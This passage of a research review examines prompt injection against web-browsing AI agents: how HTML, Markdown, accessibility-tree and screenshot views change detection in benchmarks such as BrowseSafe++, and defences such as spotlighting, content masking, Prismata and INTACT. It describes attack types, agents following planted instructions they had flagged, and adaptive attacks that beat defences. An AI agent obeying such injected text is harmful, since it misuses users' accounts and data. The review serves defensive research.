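Researchers choose a single view mostly for practical reasons. Korgul and colleagues ruled out full HTML because of its length. They chose the accessibility tree because it works with the widest range of models and delivers the injected text exactly as written. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which measures how well agents use a computer, gives all seven model families only screenshots.

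The view also affects how capable an agent is. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested the same models on phone tasks with screenshots alone and with screenshots plus a structured list of what was on the screen. The leading models completed 20% to 29% of tasks from screenshots alone, and adding the list helped the stronger ones. An agent that gets further through a task sees more of the text an attacker has planted and can carry out more of the attacker's instructions. A view could therefore raise the attack success rate just by making the agent more capable.

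In their one comparison between views, Korgul and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash work on a copy of Google Calendar with either the accessibility tree alone or the tree and a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials (8.7%) with the tree alone and in 11 of 105 (10.5%) with both.

That difference is not statistically significant, but the test was too small to show that the views are equivalent. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a 6-point drop to a 10-point rise when the screenshot is added, so the screenshot could have doubled the injections' success rate without the test detecting it. The model was also inconsistent on one calendar injection, clicking the link in one run and dismissing it as a distraction in another with the same setup. It completed the user's own task in only 12.5% of trials with the tree and 8.6% with the tree and screenshot, so the results describe an agent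 that usually failed at its assigned task.

The comparison also provides little evidence about whether an agent suffers from losing structural cues when a page is flattened. Both versions included the accessibility tree, so it tested only whether extra visual cues help. Korgul and colleagues write that they tried all three kinds of view, including HTML, and saw very small differences, but they publish figures only for these two conditions.

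### One injection in four views

The largest comparison so far is *BrowseSafe++* (October 2026), in which Yuetian Chen, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues extended the BrowseSafe detection benchmark. The extended benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in that one contains an injection. Each page comes as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a full-page screenshot.

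Most of the injections come from real pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team, from Perplexity and Purdue University, used a classifier and a list of typical phrases to pick out about 1.15 million candidates. Three language models each judged twice whether a page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent, and the team kept pages where at least four of the six judgments were yes. Another model replaced names and other private details in the surrounding page but left the injection's wording unchanged. This produced 32,187 pairs, and the other 6,488 reuse injections from the older benchmark.

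After converting each page, the team had Claude Sonnet 5 check that the injection appeared in all four views of the attacked page and that the clean page looked harmless in all four. If a pair failed, they moved the injection to another place on the page and tried again. They dropped pairs that still failed after three attempts, which was 30% of the pairs built from real pages.

The four-view experiment by Khodayari and colleagues would have counted an injection deleted by the converter as one the model had resisted. The check prevents this error in BrowseSafe++, where the injected text should be present in every view. If a model then does worse on Markdown than on HTML, the difference is not due to a deleted injection.

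Each attacked page has a clean copy, so a detector has to respond to the injection to score well. If the attacked pages came from forums and the clean ones from newspapers, it could score well by recognising forums.

However, the control excludes injections that some converters remove, so BrowseSafe++ can't show how often a change of view would protect an agent by deleting an attack. The control may also be less strict than it sounds. About 5% of the injections have placement labels such as "HTML comment", "hidden form field" or "data attribute", which don't normally appear in a screenshot. These labels may record where the injections were before the team moved them, but BrowseSafe++ doesn't explain this.

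### How the view changes detection

The team gave 16 models the text views of 9,175 test pairs and asked whether each page contained an injection. They also tested BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector they had trained on other pairs from the benchmark. The table shows F1 for some of these, with the share of clean pages wrongly flagged in brackets.

| Model | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
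| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 (1%) | 0.933 (7%) | 0.930 (6%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 (14%) | 0.913 (15%) | 0.916 (14%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 (21%) | 0.890 (21%) | 0.897 (19%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.889 (23%) | 0.901 (19%) | 0.907 (18%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 (25%) | 0.895 (21%) | 0.874 (28%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 (4%) | 0.849 (4%) | 0.844 (5%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.791 (17%) | 0.704 (11%) | 0.763 (12%) |
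| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.722 (30%) | 0.701 (15%) | 0.706 (35%) |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.544 (45%) | 0.606 (52%) | 0.641 (63%) |

The ranking of the models depends on the view. GPT-5.5 beats Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 on HTML, but both overtake it on Markdown, and on the accessibility tree Sonnet 5 falls behind again. The paper measures the overall agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

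The τ between the HTML and Markdown rankings was 0.79, so switching from HTML to Markdown reversed the order of about 14 of the 136 possible pairs among the 17 detectors. Many of these reversals involve small differences. The switch changed the leading models' F1 by at most about 0.02, but it lowered DeepSeek V3.1's by 0.087 and raised Mistral NeMo's by 0.062. Eleven of the 16 models scored lower on Markdown than on HTML.

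The kind of attack made a larger difference. Recall in Markdown fell by 13.69 to 15.91 points for injections that try to change an agent's preferences, tempt it with tools or give it a new role. It fell by only 4.17 points for those that openly tell the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. This pattern is consistent with markup helping models recognise attacks that aren't obvious from their wording. *WAInjectBench*, an earlier benchmark, also found that detectors perform well on explicit attacks but poorly on subtle ones.

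Another possible explanation is that the team cut Markdown pages off at 40,000 characters, which may have removed the injection from very long pages. That alone wouldn't explain why some kinds of attack lost more effectiveness than others, unless those kinds tend to appear on longer pages or further down. The paper doesn't specify which models these figures cover.

Another possibility is that models are simply slower to raise an alarm when they read Markdown. The test set has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, so recall follows from two published figures:

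recall = 2 × accuracy − 1 + false-positive rate

For GPT-OSS 20B, this gives about 74% on HTML and 62% on Markdown. But its false alarms also fell, from 30% of clean pages to 15%, and its overall accuracy rose slightly. HTML is full of scripts and attributes that a small model may mistake for signs of an attack, and removing them seems to have made this one less likely to flag any page. That would reduce its detection of subtle attacks more than blatant ones, which is the pattern the paper reports. The false-alarm figures cover all attack types together, so they don't show which explanation is right.

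BrowseSafe-Guard's results give some evidence that HTML contains information that helps detect injections. The model was trained on all three text views, but it caught more injections and raised fewer false alarms on HTML than on the other two. The information could be the kind of cue a person gets from layout, or it could be a trace that the team's software left in the code when it inserted the injection, which wouldn't help against a real attacker.

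### Combining the views

The same model also catches different attacks in different views. GPT-OSS 20B found 73.70% of the injections in its best single view, and 87.68% when an attack counted as caught if the model flagged any of the three text views. DeepSeek V3.1 gained 9.38 points the same way.

Combining views also adds up their false alarms. GPT-OSS 20B wrongly flagged 35% of clean pages in the accessibility tree alone, so a rule that acts on any flag would block at least that many harmless pages. Some of the gain may also come from varying the input rather than from the views themselves, since any change to the input can alter a borderline answer. The team did not compare three views with three slightly different requests about the same view.

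A language mismatch between the injection and the page is a useful cue in every view, even in plain text with no formatting. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because the injection is in English and the page isn't.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Being able to detect an injection did not reliably keep a model from following it during a task. The team gave 15 of the models a user's task on each attacked page, in Markdown, along with simulated tools for actions such as sending email and opening web addresses. Another model judged whether they had followed the injection. In 11,035 cases a model followed one, and in 8,182 of those (74.15%) the same model had flagged the same page in the separate detection test.

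Models had flagged 74% of the injections they followed, which doesn't mean that they follow 74% of the injections they flag. To show how often models follow injections they have flagged, the table compares the share of attacked Markdown pages that each model flagged, calculated with the formula above, with the share that it both flagged and followed.

| Model | Flagged (derived) | Flagged and followed |
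|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98% | 19.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 93% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 1.6% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised nearly all the injections, but Sonnet 5 followed about one in five of those it recognised and GPT-5.5 about one in fifty. Detection scores are evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave.

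Average recall on Markdown across 14 of the 15 models is about 78%, close to the 74% of followed injections that models had flagged. Recognising an attack therefore seems to have made little difference to whether models obeyed it. The comparison is loose because models that followed many injections count for more in the 74%. The high share of flagged pages is also partly due to how the benchmark was built. The team included a page only if GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly agreed that it contained an injection, which left out the attacks that strong models tend to miss.

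The two tests also used different instructions. The detection request explained what prompt injection is and told the model to look for it. The task request didn't mention attacks and told the agent to carry out every step itself without pausing for confirmation. A model that can recognize an injection may still not look for one unless it has a reason to. Similarly, the models in Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment could name the more reliable observer and still disregard that observer's record.

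The judge also applied a low standard for following an injection, counting even an attempted tool call or an answer in a language that only the injection had asked for. In a stricter test on 1,024 tasks, where the attacker's goal had to be met, the original injections worked on Sonnet 5 only 2.05% of the time.

Across seven agents in that test, unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, while injections adapted to the agent succeeded on 30.66% to 95.41%. Tests with fixed injections therefore understate the risk.

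BrowseSafe++ ran the task test only on Markdown, so it shows how the view affects recognition, but not how it affects obedience. The two are only loosely connected, so the drop in recall on Markdown doesn't show that obedience rises.

### Agents that see only a screenshot

Unlike Markdown, screenshots keep the page's visual layout, but they lose tags, element roles and link addresses. If layout helps models judge text as it helps people, models should spot injections more easily in screenshots.

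BrowseSafe++ tested four inexpensive models on screenshots, and all four did worse than on text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the smallest drop, with an F1 of 0.787 on screenshots and 0.832 on the accessibility tree. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 0.739 on HTML to 0.648. GPT-5.4 nano fell from 0.784 on the tree to 0.375, catching about 25% of injections instead of 90%. Its false alarm rate also fell, from 39% to 7%, so it may have had trouble reading the images and let most of them pass. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots scored 0.933, the same as the text version on Markdown, so the images clearly contained enough information to detect injections. BrowseSafe++ did not test the strongest models on screenshots, and its screenshots show the whole page, whereas an agent usually sees one screenful at a time.

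Research on dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, gives a better idea of whether agents benefit from seeing the layout. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added such designs to 55 live shopping and service websites and tested five agents and 29 people. Two of the agents saw only screenshots, and the other three also received a list of the page's elements. One design, false hierarchy, makes the option that benefits the site more prominent than the alternative. Agents and people generally avoided it more than 85% of the time, but they avoided boxes ticked in advance, confusing wording and hidden costs less than half the time. Visual prominence alone seems to have influenced these agents less than the wording and default settings did.

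Adding vision can make an agent do worse on pages with dark patterns. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested three agents with and without vision. With vision, the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and avoided the trap fell or stayed the same. *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested GLM-4.5V with the accessibility tree, with only the coordinates of clickable elements, and with a screenshot that had those elements marked. The marked screenshot gave the highest task success, 46.7%, but also left the agent more vulnerable, with dark patterns working 65.0% of the time. The paper suggests that some dark patterns exploit visual cues. However, an agent that completes more tasks also has more chances to fall into a trap, which complicates this comparison as it does comparisons of injection attacks.

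Injected instructions can be visible in a screenshot. *VPI-Bench* (2025) placed visible instructions in imitations of five services, including Amazon and an email site, across 306 test cases. Agents that worked through the browser often followed the instructions without resistance. Agents that operated the computer from screenshots were sometimes more cautious, but attacks still succeeded at high rates.

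*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pages with pop-ups that resembled routine notices, such as a request to sign in again. The visible text contained nothing suspicious. The harmful part was the address behind the button, which was in the HTML but not on the screen. A small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, controlled both an agent that received only screenshots and one that also received a list of the page's clickable elements. With no defence in place, the attacker achieved its goal in 92.0% of 540 runs with screenshots alone and in 89.3% of 540 runs with the list.

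As the paper describes it, the second agent's list contained each element's number, role and label, but not the address it led to. A person can see that address by hovering over a button, but neither agent could see it, and it was the one detail that would have exposed the attack. The result shows that adding some structure doesn't help when the relevant cue is missing. It doesn't show that markup in general gives almost no protection, because the experiment didn't test whether the model would have used the address if the list had included it.

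The missing markup also limits which safeguards will work. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most injection detectors need HTML or other text, which a screenshot-only agent doesn't have. The paper's own detector checks the readable text in the screenshot for instructions to act. It also measures how much the brightness varies across the page, on the theory that injected content makes a page look unusually smooth. In the paper's tests, the detector reached an F1 of 0.75, against 0.71 for GPT-4o with a detection prompt, and took under two seconds per page.

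On the pop-up pages, the detector cut the attacker's success rate from 92.0% to 24.3% for the agent that saw only screenshots, and from 89.3% to 15.9% for the agent that also had the element list. But Zhang, Zhong and colleagues found that nearly all the detector's alarms came from its brightness measure. For the agent with the element list, plain borders around the screenshots alone triggered the detector on most pages, whatever the pop-up asked the agent to do.

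## Defences that restore the source and structure of page text

The brightness check looks for signs of an attack in a page's appearance. Other defences restore information that the page lost in conversion. The simplest restore the boundary between the user's request and the web page, while newer systems restore the record of who wrote each page element.

### Marking outside text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) proposed spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The application alters outside text before the model reads it, so that all of the text carries a sign of its source. It can wrap the text in delimiters, insert a mark throughout, or encode it. With a caret between the words, the hiker's comment would reach the model as "Nobody^needs^a^filter^above^the^tree^line." The prompt explains the mark and tells the model not to follow instructions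 in marked text. On GPT models of the time, spotlighting cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%.

Later tests of spotlighting were less encouraging. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), it cut the success rate of disguised injections from 14.4% to 6.7% on Claude Haiku, but on a Llama model the rate went from 22.2% to 23.3%. Each figure comes from 90 trials, so the improvement on Haiku amounts to seven fewer successful attacks. *AgentShield* (2026) found that spotlighting gave no benefit or made attacks more successful in three of four models. Spotlighting is also weaker against attackers who adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports success rates as low as 1% for a benchmark's fixed attacks, but human testers produced 265 attacks that got past spotlighting.

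Spotlighting may work for a reason other than showing the model where text came from. Google's version puts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that this helps mainly by breaking up the phrases that trigger the model, so that it no longer recognises them as instructions. The test on disguised injections fits this explanation, because paraphrasing the outside text lowered their success rate on all three models, from 21.1% to 3.3% for Gemini, although it adds no information about the text's source.

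Microsoft (2025) uses spotlighting as one of several layers of defence, and Microsoft separately announced that it was offering spotlighting to developers as part of Prompt Shields, its injection filter. Spotlighting does little to help an agent tell the parts of a page apart, because it marks the review, the footnote, the rival's advert and the hiker's comment the same way.

### Comparing extracted text with the rendered page

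Many converters also pass on hidden text without marking it as hidden. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) detects hidden prompts by comparing the text a program extracts with what a person would see. The tool splits a web page or PDF into blocks and compares each block with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts, such as a request for a positive review. When a block resembles one of these phrases, the tool takes a picture of the smallest area that contains the block and runs character recognition on it. If the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the picture, it reports a hidden prompt.

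Because of this comparison, PhantomLint can work without information about how the writer hid the text. Murray hid prompts in 26 test documents, using methods that included tiny type, text placed off the page and a font whose characters are all blank. The tool found every prompt. The character recognition could sometimes read almost-white letters on a white background, which a person would probably miss, so Murray had the tool blur low-contrast areas first.

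PhantomLint also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of them CVs and research papers. However, Murray had collected many of these by searching for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the result may not hold for prompts with other wording. Among 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, the tool raised three alarms, all false (about 0.092%). It averaged 68 seconds per conference paper and 44 seconds per document in the other set. That may be acceptable for screening job applications, but it is slow for an agent that opens many pages.

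The phrase list reduces false alarms, but like Khodayari and colleagues' keyword search, it would probably miss a hidden factual claim. The tool also ignores visible text, including the hiker's comment and the instructions that Chen and colleagues put in a privacy policy.

### Masking what the site owner labels

Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, keep untrusted text away from the agent. The site owner adds an attribute to every element whose content the owner can't vouch for, such as reviews, comments and adverts. Before the agent sees the page, a script hides their content and puts a placeholder, such as "id: comment:3", in each element. The agent still sees the rest of the page and can tell where there is a comment.

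If the agent needs something from a masked element, it sends a question to a second model, which reads the hidden text but can't act. The agent must specify the form of the answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one of up to ten options. On the filter page, it could ask whether comment 3 reports a leak. The system discards the second model's reasoning and passes on only an answer in the specified form. A malicious comment might trick the second model into answering "yes", but that answer can't carry an instruction to order from a different shop.

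In tests on ten purpose-built websites, three agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, which Nikolić and colleagues attribute to less clutter on the page. On a working copy of GitLab, the agents sometimes needed a person's name or the contents of a file, which don't fit the permitted forms. The second model could then return free text if the user approved it.

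For the security test, the researchers strengthened WASP's attacks on GitLab and used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. The attack success rate was 17% with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. The rate rose to 6% when they mislabelled just one element, the issue description containing the injection, as trusted. These rates are rough because there were only 12 attack goals, but they show how much the guarantee depends on complete labels.

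Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand, using only 15 to 30 rules for each. For sites whose owners write no rules, they had a model write them. The model received the page's tags and class names, but the system had replaced all the text with a note of its length so that an injection could not influence the labels. This worked almost perfectly on Reddit, but the model missed about 6.9% of the element groups it should have masked on Booking and about 10.5% on GitLab. One missed element was enough to let attacks through on GitLab, so automatic labels of this quality reduce the risk but don't guarantee safety.

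Masking also can't ensure that the second model's answers are true. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the masked project names, so it asks the second model about each one in turn. If an attacker's project tricks that model into answering "yes", the agent sends the invitation from the wrong project.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that also has Zverev as a lead author, measured attacks of this kind. It assumed the worst case, in which an attacker could dictate the output of any model that read untrusted text, and found that 4.6% to 6.8% of attacks succeeded against masking. The paper's own system adds a second label, which states who may read an element, so that the agent can't paste a saved card number into a public comment. The system checks both labels before each click, page change or form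 submission, and asks the user when an action would break the rules. It blocked every attack and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks, more than masking did with any of the five models. But on sites the user trusts, the system treats unlabelled text as trusted, so a forgotten label exposes the agent to whatever the element contains.

Zverev and colleagues trust only site owners on a list the user keeps, and treat everything on other sites as untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the owner of any site the agent visits is honest. They justify this by noting that half of internet traffic goes to about 3,000 domains, most of them run by established organisations. But site operators wrote most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, and an owner who writes instructions for agents is unlikely to label them as untrusted.

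### Deciding how to use a text before reading it

With masking, the second model's answer goes back to the agent, which then decides what to do with it. *Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order. In its example, a shopkeeper asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's Description field. The agent sees the masked page and writes a short program for its next action, fetching the review and typing it into that field. An isolated model reads the review only after the agent has written the program.

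The agent receives only a reference to the review's text, which the program can type but not interpret. If the review contains an instruction to paste the review into the Title field, the program still types that instruction into the Description field with the rest of the text. Another model locates the field on the masked screen, so a misleading advert can't redirect the click. The agent writes a new program at each step, which lets it respond to changes on the page.

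This flexibility helps the agent complete tasks. In 6,000 runs on 400 tasks, Secure-CUA completed 53.55%, against 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA, an earlier design that writes one program for the whole task in advance. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better with the defence on all four websites, while Claude Opus 5 lost as much as 13.4 percentage points on one of them. Nearly half of the queries asked for free text, which Nikolić and colleagues' system supplies only with the user's approval.

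The defence also made tasks take about three times as long, averaging 426 seconds. Choudhary and colleagues ran no attacks against it and rely instead on a proof, which assumes that someone has correctly labelled everything an attacker might control. They wrote the labels for their own tests by hand.

### Inferring authorship from the markup

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to infer who wrote each part of a page, and requires nothing from site owners. The model sorts each part into one of four classes: the site's developer, a user, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an external party such as an advertiser. It relies on headings, class names, accessibility labels and the position of an element in the DOM.

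The model classifies the page from the top of the DOM down, which protects it from the text it is classifying. At each step, it sees an element and the elements that enclose it, but not what is inside. On the filter page, it would reach a section with the class name "comments" and classify it as user content. Everything inside would inherit that label without the model seeing the hiker's words. The model can't change a label after assigning it, and no element can have more authority than the one that encloses it.

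A separate check looks at every button, link and form field. For each one, a model sees the user's task, the element's own text and the elements that enclose it, and decides whether the task requires the element. Prismata then applies whichever result is stricter:

permission = min(permission from the task check, permission from the authorship check)

Another model receives only the user's request and selects the classes of author whose content the task needs. Ordinary code removes content by other classes of author from the agent's view and makes the remaining outside content read-only. It also rejects any action that exceeds an element's permission.

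Villa and colleagues tested Prismata against three kinds of malicious pop-up, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. The average attack success rate fell from 85.5% to 0.7%, and the share of tasks the agent completed under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%. Without attacks, Prismata lowered task success from 29.9% to 26.6%, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent could otherwise do. The results for pop-ups may not apply to comments. When the user wants the best-reviewed filter, Prismata has to leave the reviews visible, and an injection in one of them can reach the agent. The agent could then act on the injection only through controls that the task also needs.

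The cues can also mislead the labelling model. An attacker's text might influence the model if it encloses a button or link and no earlier heading or class name signals that the text is untrusted. Villa and colleagues measured how often these conditions occur in 5,664 pages with 90,408 pieces of untrusted content. Of these pieces, 1,086 contained something clickable or fillable, and 94 of those had no earlier cue. They report this as 0.10% of all the untrusted content, but it is 8.7% of the cases where the cue was needed. Most of the 94 were ordinary links, which they consider low-risk. They used language models to annotate the pages, so the survey could have missed untrusted content that such models fail to recognise.

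In a smaller check, a security expert spent about an hour labelling each of 20 harmless pages. For each of the six models tested, the expert agreed with letting through more than 93% of the elements that the model's labels allowed. Even so, a single error in the right place is enough for an attacker. Class names can also be uninformative. Nikolić and colleagues found that many on Booking's site are strings like "ss133neaa".

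This labelling adds time and cost. In matched runs on 20 tasks, the models' total running time was about two and a half times as long with Prismata, although some of their work may have overlapped. The cost rose by 47%, even though the system reused labels from similar pages.

### Recording which script wrote each element

Iqbal objects to relying on cues because a third-party script can write a plain paragraph into an article without leaving any. The browser attributes such text to the site, which is why it misattributed 58.7% of third-party elements in Iqbal's survey. This gap affects products already in use, such as Google's Chrome agent, which hides embedded frames from websites unrelated to the task but can't apply this check to text that a third-party script has written directly into the page.

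Iqbal's system, INTACT, records authorship while the page loads. It adds its own code to the browser functions that create or change elements. When a script calls one of these functions, INTACT identifies the script and stores the script's owner with the element. If it can't identify the script, it treats the element as untrusted. It also records what each element can do, using rules based on the HTML and accessibility standards. For example, it records that a button can be clicked but a paragraph can't.

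To plan a task, the model first chooses the most relevant part of the page, then considers its elements one at a time. For each element, the model sees the user's request, the element's own code and text, and a log of earlier steps that contains no text from other elements. In one of Iqbal's examples, the user wants to search a shop for paper towels. When the model reaches the search button, the log shows that the model has just typed into a field in the same form, so it decides to click the button.

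Ordinary code then carries out the plan. It rejects any step that its target element doesn't support, and asks the user before acting on an element that a third party created or changed. If a comment tells the agent to press the order button, the model can only act on the comment itself, which has nothing to press.

INTACT's planner let through 12.8% of attacks, compared with 73.1% for the conventional planner, which reads the whole page at once. Iqbal told the model to follow injections even when they conflicted with the user's task, to find out what an agent could still do once an attacker had persuaded it. The figures therefore don't measure how often an ordinary agent obeys injections. The conventional agent would have carried out the attacker's steps, while INTACT would have asked the user for permission.

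Attacks that directed the agent to another element almost never succeeded. Attacks that asked it to use the attacker's own button or field succeeded more often, in 43% to 46% of cases when a script had written the button or field into the main page. A "Continue" button looks like a normal next step when the model sees it alone. The planner never copied data from the rest of the page into an attacker's field, because it hadn't seen that data, whereas the conventional planner did so in 345 of 546 attempts.

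The remaining protection depends on users refusing suspicious requests. INTACT would have asked for permission in 112 of 1,091 ordinary tasks, just over half of them because of cookie dialogs and similar notices. In another 22 tasks, the supposed third party was a second domain belonging to the site. Users who approve such requests out of habit may also approve an attacker's.

Iqbal reports that INTACT disrupted 3.7% of tasks, based on 40 tasks for which a language model judged the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. For many tasks, the model gave no clear verdict on at least one of the plans. The 40 make up 6.5% of the 611 tasks with a clear verdict on both. The same model had also made the plans, and nobody carried them out. INTACT's planner can't compare information across elements, so it handles requests such as finding the cheapest filter poorly.

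Planning took a median of 83 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that considering elements in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

Like Nikolić and colleagues, Iqbal assumes that the site is honest, and INTACT treats everything the site's own server delivers as trusted. If the camping website stores its readers' comments itself, INTACT records the hiker's comment as the site's own text. INTACT would still keep the comment from influencing the order button, because it considers elements separately. But if the comment contained a link, INTACT could click it without asking the user.

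### Who wrote a text and what it is for

Even a perfect record of authorship would not show an agent that a footnote qualifies a claim. The table shows how the rules of three systems apply to the filter page, assuming that an advertising company's script inserted the advert, the site's server delivered everything else, and every label is correct.

| Part of the page | Untrusted Content Masking | Prismata | INTACT |
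|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of 99% | Shown | Developer | Site's own |
| Footnote disputing it | Shown | Developer | Site's own |
| Commission disclosure | Shown | Developer | Site's own |
| Rival's advert | Placeholder | External; removed unless needed | Third party; actions need permission |
| Hiker's comment | Placeholder | User; removed or read-only | Site's own |

All three systems treat the claim and the footnote alike because the same site published both, and none records that the 99% figure came from the manufacturer. INTACT might even make the footnote less useful, because the separation that protects the order from the hiker's comment also keeps the footnote from the planner when it decides whether to use the order button. The laboratory's failure to reproduce the figure therefore can't affect that decision.

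Knowing who wrote a text doesn't establish whether it is true, either. A stranger's comment that the filter leaks may be the most useful sentence on the page, and a system that removes user content would hide it. To show the agent that a sentence is a caveat, a system would have to label the sentence's function, much as Zhao and colleagues' parser labelled the role of coloured text, and link it to the claim it limits. None of these systems labels caveats this way, and the studies measured attacks and completed tasks, not whether agents gave caveats proper weight.

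A trustworthy source can also deliver malicious text. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested trust labels that a browser attaches to the tools websites offer to agents. With labels alone, 89% of injections in tool descriptions and 48% of those in the content tools returned still succeeded. The browser assigns the label when a site registers a tool, before the returned content exists. Having other models judge the content as well cut successes to 0 for tool descriptions and 2 for returned content in 80 trials. However, the defence then depends again on a model's judgement of the text, which INTACT is designed to avoid.

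### Web formats that record authorship

Sites could record authorship in HTML without waiting for a new language. Using the attribute proposed by Zverev and colleagues, the camping website could label its comments like this:

```html
<section class="comments" data-ifc-integrity="untrusted">
  <p>Nobody needs a filter above the tree line.</p>
</section>
```

Everything inside the section inherits the label, so the site would have to add it only once, in its comment template. Nikolić and colleagues want website developers and standards bodies to adopt such labels. They compare the labels to Content Security Policy, a standard that lets a site specify which security restrictions the browser should enforce. They also note that OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility labels so that its Atlas browser can use their pages more reliably.

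Iqbal draws the opposite conclusion from Content Security Policy, because sites have adopted it slowly and incompletely. Iqbal also argues that owners can't label everything in advance, since outside scripts add and change elements while the page is open, and the owner may not know which companies those scripts belong to. A site can label the box it reserves for adverts, but not a paragraph that an advertising script writes elsewhere. Recording authorship in the browser would cover both the box and the paragraph. INTACT currently records authorship with code that a page's own scripts could tamper with, so a secure version would need browser makers to build the recording into their browsers.

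Bandara and colleagues propose a format with four levels of human supervision and a cryptographic record of where content came from. Their main concern is that AI systems will produce text from other AI-written text until it loses its connection to human knowledge. A statement that a person supervised the filter review would help with that problem, but it would not identify the hiker as the author of the comment below it. A cryptographic signature also can't show that a statement is true, only who signed it.

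Villa and colleagues see some existing incentives for better markup, since search engines and accessibility rules already reward descriptive headings and labels. Those incentives favour labels that explain the page's structure, so a site can satisfy search engines and accessibility rules without stating who wrote each part. Shops and banks have a more direct reason to label text written by outsiders, because an injected comment could make an agent misuse a customer's account on their site.

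Agent developers would have to change their software too. Liu and colleagues' HTML filter, for example, would delete the authorship label shown above before the model saw the page. Zverev and colleagues avoid this by having the program that controls the agent read and enforce the labels, without showing them to the model.
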